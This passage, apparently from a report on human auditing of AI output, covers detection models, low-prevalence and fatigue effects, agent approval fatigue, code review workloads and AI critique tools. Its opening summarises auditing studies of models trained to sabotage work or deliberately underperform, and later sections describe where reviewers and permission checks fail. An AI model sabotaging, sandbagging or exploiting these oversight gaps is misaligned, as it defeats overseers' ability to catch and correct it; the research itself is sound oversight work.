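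Two tests that included sound models had very different results. In the more encouraging one, Treutlein and colleagues gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it. With the help of an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test conversations, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time.

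The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three bad models. Evidence against the other two was lost in the averages, and the auditor found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations, so a human reader was essential. But the test had only one human auditor, and Treutlein and colleagues warn that models that hide their aims or recognise when they are being tested could be much harder to catch.

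Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe the other test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Investigators had to judge which of five models were performing below their ability. They classified only one correctly and wrongly flagged all three that were not underperforming. When they could also train the models further, they classified two correctly. The models were designed to be difficult to classify, which probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's result.

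### What an audit can do about faults it cannot exclude

Auditing for deliberate flaws and hidden aims is worthwhile even though a clean result can't rule them out. If auditors catch and stop a fifth of the outputs with a certain flaw, a fifth fewer of those outputs do harm. Catching the first one may also lead the organisation to the cause.

Other checks can add to this. Suppose reading catches 30% of wrong analyses and automated tests catch 40%. Staff also repeat a random tenth of all analyses, and a repeat exposes 90% of the wrong ones. If the checks miss faults independently, a wrong analysis escapes all three with probability

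0.7 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.38

so together they catch about 62%, twice as many as reading alone. If the tests already catch everything that reading catches, the total is only about 45%. The organisation gains most from checks that find different faults.

Repeating work is particularly useful against faults that neither reading nor testing reveals. In the example, it has only a 9% chance of exposing such a fault in any one analysis. But if the fault affects 25 analyses, and each repeat succeeds or fails independently, the chance of exposing it at least once is 1 − 0.91^25, or about 91%. Repeating work therefore protects well against harm that builds up over many outputs, but it would probably miss a fault in a single disastrous one, so an organisation should repeat all the work that could lead to such a disaster.

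Sometimes an organisation can remove a fault without being able to detect it. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in every model that had been holding back. The training sometimes improved sound models too, so improvement was not a reliable sign that a model had been holding back. But an organisation that mainly wants good work can give all its models this training without knowing which need it. Taylor and colleagues caution that the fault they built into their models may be easier to remove than one that arises naturally, and they tested only tasks with clear right answers.

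## How time, rarity and volume limit attention

An auditor with the right knowledge and documents can still miss a visible fault if she reads too fast, is tired, or has stopped expecting faults because they are rare. Psychologists have measured the effect of rarity in dozens of experiments, mostly with pictures instead of text, but much of the advice about tired reviewers rests on argument.

### Minutes per output

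In *Counting the Bandages*, Solomon Lijo models checking as a search. If a draft contains a fault, the chance that a reviewer finds it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time needed to find a fault that is there. The formula comes from a 1946 report on search that Bernard Koopman wrote for the US Navy. It assumes that the searcher looks steadily, with no better idea of where the target is as time goes on. If κ is 5 minutes, a reviewer finds 33% of faults in two minutes, 63% in five and 86% in ten.

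An organisation can estimate κ by running its planted-error test with a time limit. If auditors find 33% of the errors in two minutes, κ is about 5. The organisation can check whether the formula fits by giving a second group ten minutes. If that group finds 60% of the errors instead of the 86% the formula predicts, extra time has probably stopped helping, and the auditors may lack the knowledge or documents to find the rest.

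An auditor who reads more slowly finds more faults in each output but covers fewer outputs. Suppose the auditor has six hours a day, needs two minutes to open each output and its records, and 2% of outputs are faulty. The table compares four reading times under two assumptions. "Steady search" is Koopman's formula with κ = 5. "Slow start" uses 1 − e^(−(V/5)²), which suits faults that an auditor can notice only after understanding most of the output.

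| Reading time | Outputs per day | Detection rate, steady search | Caught in 100 days | Detection rate, slow start | Caught in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 | 18% | 44 | 4% | 9 |
| 4 minutes | 60 | 55% | 66 | 47% | 57 |
| 8 minutes | 36 | 80% | 57 | 92% | 66 |
| 18 minutes | 18 | 97% | 35 | Almost 100% | 36 |

With steady search, the auditor catches the most faulty outputs by spending about four minutes on each output, even though she misses nearly half the faults in the outputs she reads. With a slow start, eight minutes is better. A misspelled drug name probably fits the steady-search assumption, and a missing warning the slow-start one. Neither curve comes from observing people read documents, so the table shows why reading speed is worth measuring, but not which speed is best. An output that could do serious harm deserves a long reading even if that lowers the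 total number of faulty outputs caught.

Lijo tested the steady-search formula on the AI reviewer that caught more planted defects when it could look up more lines. The first lookup helped far more than any later one, partly because the reviewer picked the defective line twice as often as it would have by chance. Koopman's curve fitted the results slightly better than a straight line did, but the experiment used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups. Lijo also warns that the experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

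### Rare faults

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using an artificial baggage-screening task. When they cut target prevalence from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Later experiments have repeated the finding many times. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It describes an earlier meta-analysis that confirmed the effect, and studies in which the effect influenced radiologists and airport security officers much as it did novices.

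The main cause seems to be that people become less ready to report a target, while their ability to tell targets from other things stays about the same. Suppose the people in Wolfe's task wrongly flagged 7% of the empty bags when half the bags contained a target. Their d′ would then be 2.95. If it stayed there while their misses rose to 30%, their false-alarm rate would fall to under 1%. They would be just as good at recognising a weapon but would want more evidence before reporting one. According to a leading account that Caruso and colleagues describe, people also have a threshold for how long they search before giving up.

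Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They compared searches at 10% and 50% target prevalence among 60 members of the public, and attribute most misses of rare targets to drifting attention. An instruction to flag anything doubtful could correct excessive caution about flagging, but it would do little for an auditor whose attention has drifted.

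Recent experiments suggest that rarity may have little effect unless people get feedback on their answers. Caruso and colleagues describe one on road hazards in which the effect appeared only with feedback. Another, on identifying abnormal blood cells, had the same result with both novices and experts. A likely reason is that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In some tasks where people sort items into categories, rarity without feedback had the opposite effect, and people began to count more borderline cases as targets.

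If this carries over from other tasks to audits, a clinic that told its nurses after every sound draft that they had been right to pass it might make them less likely to flag the next faulty one. Giving feedback only on planted errors would more likely lead them to expect faults.

The laboratory results also don't show how large the effect is in audits of text. Finding a knife in an X-ray image takes seconds and mostly requires recognising a shape, whereas noticing that a reply ignores a patient's medicines takes reading and thought. In most of the experiments, targets were also much more common than faults are in many audits. Caruso and colleagues included studies with a low prevalence of 1% to 30%, but ten faulty outputs in 100,000 is a prevalence of 0.01%. A test in which 40% of items are faulty is still likely to overstate detection in ordinary work. If auditors' misses rose as much as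 those in Wolfe's task, a detection rate of 93% in the test would fall to 70% on the job.

Researchers have tested several remedies for the effect of rarity. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried changes such as having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only one change helped people find more of the rare targets. The researchers inserted short bursts of common targets with feedback between longer periods of rare targets without feedback. This also increased false alarms. Forcing slower responses may still have some value, since Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which it reduced the bias.

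The evidence on planting extra targets is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* presents them as a way to reduce misses, while *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concludes that they did not improve detection over screening each image twice. Both can be true if planted targets help someone working alone, but no more than a second reader would. Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets carried unequal rewards, but prevalence still affected their performance more than reward did.

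### Long sessions

Psychologists call a fall in detection during a long watch the vigilance decrement. The typical task resembles a radar operator's job, in which the display sets the pace and someone who looks away can miss a signal for good. An auditor's text stays on the screen until she has finished, so she can pause or reread a sentence without missing anything. But she can also speed up as she tires, so a decline may appear as less time spent on each text rather than as signals missed while she looked away.

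A large experiment with self-paced work suggests that detection does fall. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the agent in a test environment. They knew that researchers were evaluating them but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

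Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests, and they may have read less carefully from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing manual approval with its own automated check. The fall from 17% to 5% is therefore a rough indication of the effect of fatigue.

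The low overall detection rate doesn't apply directly to audits either, because the testers had their own coding task to finish. But an auditor may read far more than 50 outputs in a day, so an organisation has good reason to check whether her detection rate falls too.

An organisation can check whether auditors miss more errors as a shift goes on by planting errors at random times and comparing the share that the same auditors find in the first and last hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35%, it would need about 170 planted errors in each period. A clinic that plants ten a week across both periods would need about eight months. Reading times give a quicker but less direct warning. If auditors spend half as long on each output in the afternoon as in the morning and approve the same share, they may be reading less carefully.

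### Why a sensible reviewer checks less as the system improves

Reviewers may check less because faults have become too rare to justify the time, rather than because they are tired or careless. Suppose a full check takes 10 minutes and finds every fault, and a missed fault takes 10 hours to fix. If 5% of outputs are faulty, releasing one unchecked leads to an average of 30 minutes of repairs (5% of 600 minutes), so the check is worthwhile. If the system improves until only 0.5% are faulty, the average falls to 3 minutes, and checking takes more time than it saves. Checking saves time only when more than about 1.7% of outputs are faulty (10 ÷ 600). If the check finds only half the faults, that threshold doubles to about 3.3%.

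Reviewers can also check for longer or shorter times. Lijo uses Koopman's formula to work out the time that minimises the total cost, including the cost of missed faults:

V* = κ ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

When faults are rare enough, the best choice is not to check drafts at all. For example, suppose a check takes 5 minutes, a missed fault wastes 600 minutes, and repairing a fault that the reviewer finds takes 10 minutes. Checking is then not worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty.

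| Faulty drafts | Best checking time | Detection rate | Faulty share of released outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The system in the fourth row makes one-twentieth as many errors as the system in the first, but the same number of faulty outputs get through. The better system only saves the reviewer time. With other detection curves the released share isn't perfectly constant, but a reviewer who thinks errors are rarer will still never check more. An organisation that measured its auditors' detection rate with an old system therefore can't assume the rate will hold once the auditors know the new system is better.

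The calculation gives a good answer only if the reviewer knows the real error rate. Suppose she thinks the system makes a tenth as many errors as it does. With the other figures unchanged and a true error rate above 8.5%, she saves about 12 minutes per output, but the extra faults she misses lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If she instead thinks errors are ten times as common as they are, the net loss is only 7 minutes. It is therefore safer to assume a high rate when the true rate is uncertain.

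Lijo's experiment tested what happens when a reviewer underestimates the error rate. An AI reviewer checked briefs that each contained nine figures from companies' financial statements, and 30% of the briefs had a planted error. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, so checking every figure saved time overall if more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When he said it was 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief and looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

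Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with a wrong figure. In most of these reviews, the AI reviewer noted that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cautions that this was one model following costs written into its instructions.

The closest human evidence Lijo cites is an experiment with management consultants, on a task chosen because GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled it badly. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They may have trusted the model too much, or decided that an experiment wasn't worth much checking. Lijo points out that the published results can't distinguish these explanations.

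In most audits, the person who decides how long to check doesn't suffer the consequences of a mistake. A nurse who skips a check saves ten minutes, but the patient suffers any bleeding that results. Skipping checks can therefore make sense for the nurse but be bad policy for the clinic, which has to set a minimum standard instead of leaving each nurse to judge. Some harms also can't be measured in minutes of repair work, so the clinic shouldn't decide whether to check a dangerous dose by comparing checking time with repair time.

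Besides, nobody can know without checking that errors have become rare. With the costs in the first example, the clinic should stop full checks only if fewer than about 1.7% of drafts are faulty. To establish that with 95% confidence, its nurses would have to read about 180 randomly chosen drafts and find nothing wrong. If they recognise only half the faults, they would have to read about 360. They would also have to repeat this when the system changes.

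### How much of the output a team can read

Even auditors who never tire or grow complacent run out of hours. At 10 minutes an item and six reading hours a day, one auditor can read

6 × 60 ÷ 10 = 36 outputs

Five auditors can read 180 outputs a day. If the system produces 20,000 a day, they read 0.9% of them. If output doubles and the team stays the same size, they read 0.45%. Reading all 20,000 would take 556 auditors, and that number would double each time output doubled.

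Asking auditors to read faster helps little. Suppose the 10 minutes per output consist of two for opening the records and eight for reading, so that under steady search with κ = 5 an auditor finds 80% of the faults in the outputs she reads. With random selection, the team then catches about 0.7% of all faulty outputs. If it spends only five minutes on each output, it reads twice as many, but with three minutes of reading time the detection rate falls to 45%, and the team catches about 0.8%. It would gain far more by choosing better which outputs to read.

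An organisation that wants people to audit a fixed share of an AI system's output has to plan for auditors' time as well as computing power, although AI developers and their customers often describe computing power as the only limit. If the organisation can afford five auditors, each reading for six hours a day, and wants them to read at least 2% of the outputs at 10 minutes each, the system can produce no more than 9,000 outputs a day.

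### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how code review changed at a mid-sized software company as output outgrew the reviewers' capacity. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

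The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes, according to the company's own labels. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
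| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This would be expected if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and gave little of it to most of the extra work. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If that reflects the typical workload, each reviewer faced about three and a half times as many lines as before. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, because both the total and the unreviewed share went up.

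A reviewer who approved code without comment may have read it and found nothing wrong. The company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so part of the decline in human review was due to policy rather than lapses by individuals. These trends come from one company with no comparison group, so we can't tell from them how much of the change AI caused.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and a bug fix was no more likely than a new feature to follow an AI-written change within two weeks. These results are somewhat reassuring, but such measures miss undiscovered faults and don't show how well people understand the code. He and colleagues therefore don't rule out some harm to quality.

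The workload seems to explain the decline better than indifference to AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The labelled changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Changes weren't labelled at random, so harder tasks could account for some of these differences.

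The evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compares review rates at 224 organisations. AI-assisted pull requests were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. This gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for much of it.

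Studies also disagree on whether AI-written code takes more rounds of review. He et al. found no difference, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds. If that figure holds more widely, an organisation that plans review capacity from the number of changes alone will underestimate the work.

### Approving an agent's requests

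People who approve an agent's actions one at a time face a more extreme form of this problem, because a busy agent can ask for permission hundreds of times a day. Researchers call the resulting loss of attention approval fatigue. Figures on how often users approve these requests are striking but need careful interpretation.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. The company's August 2026 figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in a hundred were dangerous. Stronger evidence comes from the experiment in which testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands.

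Many users change their settings to get fewer permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. In a much smaller survey in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users of AI agents read requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

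These habits can contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do, so even an attentive user might have approved it. People mostly report things that went wrong, so these numbers don't measure how often automatic approval leads to harm.

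Users who approve more actions may also be supervising differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic measurements in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. Someone who lets the agent work and steps in when it goes wrong may supervise it better than someone who clicks through every request, as long as they can see the mistake in time and undo it.

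Explanations of why people approve so readily rely more on interviews and argument than on measurement. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on software practitioners' accounts, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Their position paper cites others' research, including studies of automation bias and loss of skill, but doesn't measure the decline itself.

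They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent's user has to authorise actions and keep track of a plan with many steps. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether people will adapt. Repeating Anthropic's experiment with the same users after a year would be more informative.

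### Breaks, rotation and fewer requests

The simplest remedy for approval fatigue is to ask people less often. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a tool that remembers what a user has already approved and applies it to similar actions. The tool allowed 41.9% of the agent's actions without a new request, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it to the usual prompts. They also felt better informed about what they were agreeing to. These results concern preferences and confidence, so they don't show that people catch more dangerous actions when they see fewer requests.

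According to Anthropic's figures, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and are easier to understand, which may lead people to read them more carefully. But a user can also reject a sound plan because she would rather do the work differently, so the higher rejection rate may have little to do with catching faults.

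If an organisation asks less often, it has to decide which requests to keep. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing users whether they can undo an action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation if they can't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review of 21 proposals and five commercial agents, which found that users often have to choose between repeated requests and an automated reviewer whose reasoning they can't see. Users can also write rules in advance, but a rule that suits one task may be wrong for the next.

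Mitchell and colleagues recommend several measures for people who review all day:

- enforced breaks
- rotation between tasks, or between work with AI and work without it
- shifts, so that several people share a long or high-stakes review
- review of a completed unit of work all at once, instead of each step as it happens

They base these on earlier research into attention and automation, but didn't test whether any of them improves detection by people who check AI output. Reviewers who check a whole unit at once may skim, because a large batch takes longer to read. An organisation that tries this should keep each batch small enough to read in one sitting.

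Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that an auditor who misses a planted error should take a break, change tasks or get more training. A single miss is weak evidence of fatigue, though. If auditors normally find half the planted errors, a rested auditor will miss the next one half the time and three in a row one time in eight. The organisation could instead pool results across the team to find when in a shift the detection rate usually falls, then schedule breaks before that point.

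Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance. People may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. If managers penalise short reading times, an auditor can leave an output open without reading it while she answers her email.

An organisation can test most of these measures itself. For example, it could randomly assign some days to the usual schedule and others to one with a ten-minute break every hour, then compare how many planted errors the same auditors find under each. In a six-hour day, the breaks would remove an hour of reading and cut the number of outputs each auditor reads from 36 to 30. To catch as many faults as before, the auditors would have to raise their detection rate by a fifth, for example from 50% to 60%.

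## Help from AI tools and second reviewers

An organisation can help its auditors by giving them an AI tool that points out possible faults, or by having a second person read the same output. Both can raise the detection rate, but both also produce false alarms. Auditors who use a tool may also stop looking for faults it doesn't flag.

### AI-written critiques in 2022 and 2024

OpenAI's two experiments with AI-written critiques are still useful because they compared people who had help with people who didn't, although the models they used were far weaker than today's.

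In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model to criticise summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. Paid labellers then looked for as many faults in the summaries as they could, with no time limit. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight criticisms from the model and could adopt, edit or ignore each one. The model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote others, including some who were asked to write a misleading summary with a subtle flaw.

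The writers of the misleading summaries recorded the flaws in them, which provided an answer key. Labellers found 27% of these flaws without help and 45% with the model's criticisms. Each figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 4 to 32 points.

The same writers judged similar shares of the criticisms valid, 73% from unaided labellers and 71% from aided ones. But the aided labellers made many more criticisms. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and these figures imply that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Someone following up every criticism would have more of both kinds to deal with.

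The task was also fairly easy. Leike, Wu and Yeh note that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary. The model had learned from criticisms written by the same pool of labellers, so it may have helped partly by reminding them of what their colleagues usually notice.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug for the answer key. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts, which made the test harder for AI. Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the programs. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program.

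CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. Haste is an unlikely explanation, since the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each program.

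In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone, but not more complete than CriticGPT's. They helped mainly by removing false claims. The joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than reviews by people alone.

One published example shows why this filtering matters. A program was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's location began with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would have passed. CriticGPT identified this security flaw, but it also flagged opening files only for reading as a possible source of vulnerabilities, though that choice was harmless.

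Critiques that made more claims caught more bugs and also invented more. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating several critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

quality score + weight × number of passages criticised

A higher weight favours longer critiques. The right weight depends on how much harm a missed bug does and how much time people have to check false claims. Invented bugs can also lead to wrong verdicts. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing invented bugs, but doesn't give a rate.

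In another experiment by McAleese and colleagues, AI critiques didn't significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and couldn't run the code. The researchers had generated many solutions to find hard pairs, and suspect that a single critique wasn't enough to spot the bugs in them. An aid can't help people find a fault it misses. The critic was an early version, so the result doesn't show what current tools could do.

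### From experiments to everyday code review

OpenAI has since put an AI code reviewer into daily use. Unlike CriticGPT, which read short pieces of code in isolation, it can search the whole project and run the program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that this access helped the reviewer find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI.

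At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This suggests that many of the comments were useful, but an author can make an unnecessary change or ignore a correct warning. The figure also doesn't cover the bugs the reviewer missed.

The developers deliberately accepted somewhat lower detection in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers tend to bypass a noisy tool. They express the value of a comment as

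P × S − V − (1 − P) × W

where P is the chance that the comment is right, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and W is the extra cost of a false alarm. A comment is therefore worth showing when

P > (V + W) ÷ (S + W)

If checking a comment takes 5 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 10, and catching the bug saves an hour, the comment is worth showing when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves ten hours, a 2.5% chance is enough. A setting that suits programmers' everyday work may therefore hide warnings that a safety auditor should see. OpenAI's reviewer accepts instructions that change this balance, so an organisation can use a different setting for each.

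The AI reviewer and the AI that writes much of the code are versions of the same model, which could give them the same blind spots. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that the AI had written entirely. Authors made changes after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues see no sign so far that oversight is weakening, but acknowledge that they have not measured it directly. They warn teams not to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee of safety.

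### Measuring automation bias

That mistake is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's advice and to miss what it doesn't flag. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review that found this bias affects experts too, and that training and instructions had not prevented it. Automation bias may also be one reason the management consultants who had GPT-4 did worse than those who worked without it.

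An organisation can test its own auditors for automation bias. Before the test, it runs the aid on a set of drafts, some with planted errors, and sorts them by whether the aid flagged the error, missed it, or flagged something in a sound draft. Each auditor then reads some drafts with the aid and others without it. The drafts that one auditor reads with the aid go to another auditor without it, so that differences between drafts or people don't distort the comparison. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

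| Draft | Auditors who flag it without the aid | Auditors who flag it with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, and the aid flags the fault | 45% | 85% |
| Faulty, and the aid misses the fault | 35% | 25% |
| Sound, but the aid flags something | 5% | 30% |
| Sound, and the aid flags nothing | 5% | 3% |

The second row shows auditors missing faults they would have found without the aid, and the third shows them accepting false flags. The organisation needs the middle column to tell whether auditors missed more of the faults in the second row because of the aid or because those faults were harder for everyone.

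Whether such an aid is worthwhile depends on how many faults it catches. If it flags a share *a* of them, the change in the auditors' detection rate in percentage points is

40a − 10(1 − a)

An aid that flags 60% of faults raises the rate by 20 points, from 41% to 61%. One that flags 10% lowers it by 5 points, and an aid must flag 20% to break even. An average over all faults would hide the harm in the second row, which matters if the faults the aid misses are the most dangerous.

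The test would need about 330 readings with the aid and 330 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 35% to 25%. It would need more if each auditor read several drafts. A small team could collect these readings over several months, or test only for larger effects.

Gan and Gan suggest another check, which compares auditors who have the aid with what they could achieve if they used it perfectly. If the auditor and the aid provide independent evidence, their abilities combine as

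d′² (together) = d′² (auditor alone) + d′² (aid alone)

Suppose an auditor alone detects 50% of faults and the aid alone detects 80%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. Their d′ values are about 1.65 and 2.5, so together they could reach a d′ of 2.99, which corresponds to detecting 91% of faults at the same false-alarm rate. If auditors with the aid detect only 80%, they do no better than the aid alone.

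A shortfall like this can have other causes. The auditor and the aid may detect the same faults, or the aid may give only a yes-or-no flag without a confidence level. The second row of the table helps distinguish these explanations. If auditors miss more of the faults that the aid misses, they are probably deferring to it or searching less carefully.

Auditors could read the draft and record a verdict before they see the aid's flags. This protects the first reading from the aid's influence, but it gives up the time the aid would have saved, and auditors may still skim if they know the flags will follow.

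### What AI checkers miss

An AI tool can be right about most of what it flags and still miss many errors. In *To Err Is Human*, 83% of an AI tool's flags on published papers were correct, but the tool found only 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers put into copies of their own papers. A user who has repeatedly seen the tool be right may reasonably trust its flags, but shouldn't treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a passage is correct.

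AI judges are particularly weak at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested models that check a consultation note for problems by comparing it with the transcript. The benchmark pairs each flawed note with a version that is the same except for the flaw. A judge's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rated the flawed note lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 50%. Eight judge designs scored from 79% to 94% when the flawed note contained added or altered content, but only from 50% to 63% when something was missing.

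Even those figures overstate how well the judges would do in a clinic, which has no sound version of the same note for comparison. Without one, the design that had done best with pairs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the sound notes. Two others flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the sound ones. Asking the judges to check for completeness, or asking them eight times instead of once, mostly made them flag more notes of both kinds rather than distinguish between them better.

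The weakness also appeared in a second family of models, though one design using that family detected about 20% of omissions with a false-alarm rate below 4%. The researchers ran the eight designs without extended reasoning, to match the costs of everyday use, so slower and more expensive judges may do better. Still, a clinic that buys a note checker should ask separately how many omissions it catches, because its success at catching wrong statements is a poor guide to that.

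The physicians in Biro's study missed omissions and wrong statements about equally often. If that holds more generally, an AI checker and a person have partly different weaknesses. An auditor whose checker reliably finds wrong statements should probably spend more of her own time looking for omissions.

### Checking against a list

The researchers suggest that omissions are hard for AI judges to catch because the question "is anything missing?" gives them nothing specific to look for. Their remedy is to list the facts the transcript establishes, then check the note for each one.

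One of the two versions makes the list in a separate step and checks the facts individually, while the other does everything in a single request to a model.

| Method | Notes with omissions flagged | Sound notes flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge with twins | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
| List in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| List in a single request | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The d′ values, calculated from the other columns, show a real gain in ability over the ordinary judge. The two list methods are about equally good at telling notes apart, and the second catches more mainly because it flags more readily. The second is also cheaper, but its flags are less informative than those of the step-by-step method, which always state the missing fact and how serious it is.

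Both methods still miss most omissions. With the invented numbers from the test of automation bias, an aid that flags 24.6% of faults would raise the auditors' detection rate by only about two percentage points. Neither method can handle a fact that the note omits in one place but mentions in another, such as a swollen knee that is no longer recorded in the examination section but still appears in the conclusion.

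A person can use the same approach. For example, the nurse can write down what a reply must contain before she reads the draft. An AI tool could make that list for her from the patient's question and record, without seeing the draft. She would then mark each item as present or absent and note where it appears, which would help with repeated facts. She should mark every item rather than just glance at the list before reading, because in the benchmark only about a third of the improvement came from having a list, and the rest came from giving a definite verdict on each fact.

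The benchmark tested only AI checkers, so how much a nurse would gain is uncertain. At ten seconds an item, the method would also take a nurse roughly four to five and a half minutes per consultation, because the benchmark's lists averaged between 25 and 33 essential facts, depending on the collection. For a short reply, a list of the few facts whose absence could harm the patient would be more practical.

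A list can cause automation bias too. If the tool leaves out the blood thinner, a nurse who works through the other items may feel she has checked everything. She could write down the items she considers most important before seeing the tool's list, and testers could include some omissions that the list doesn't mention.

### Two people reading the same output

A second auditor can find faults that the first one missed. If the first finds a share d₁ of the faults and the second finds a share c of those that remain, together they find

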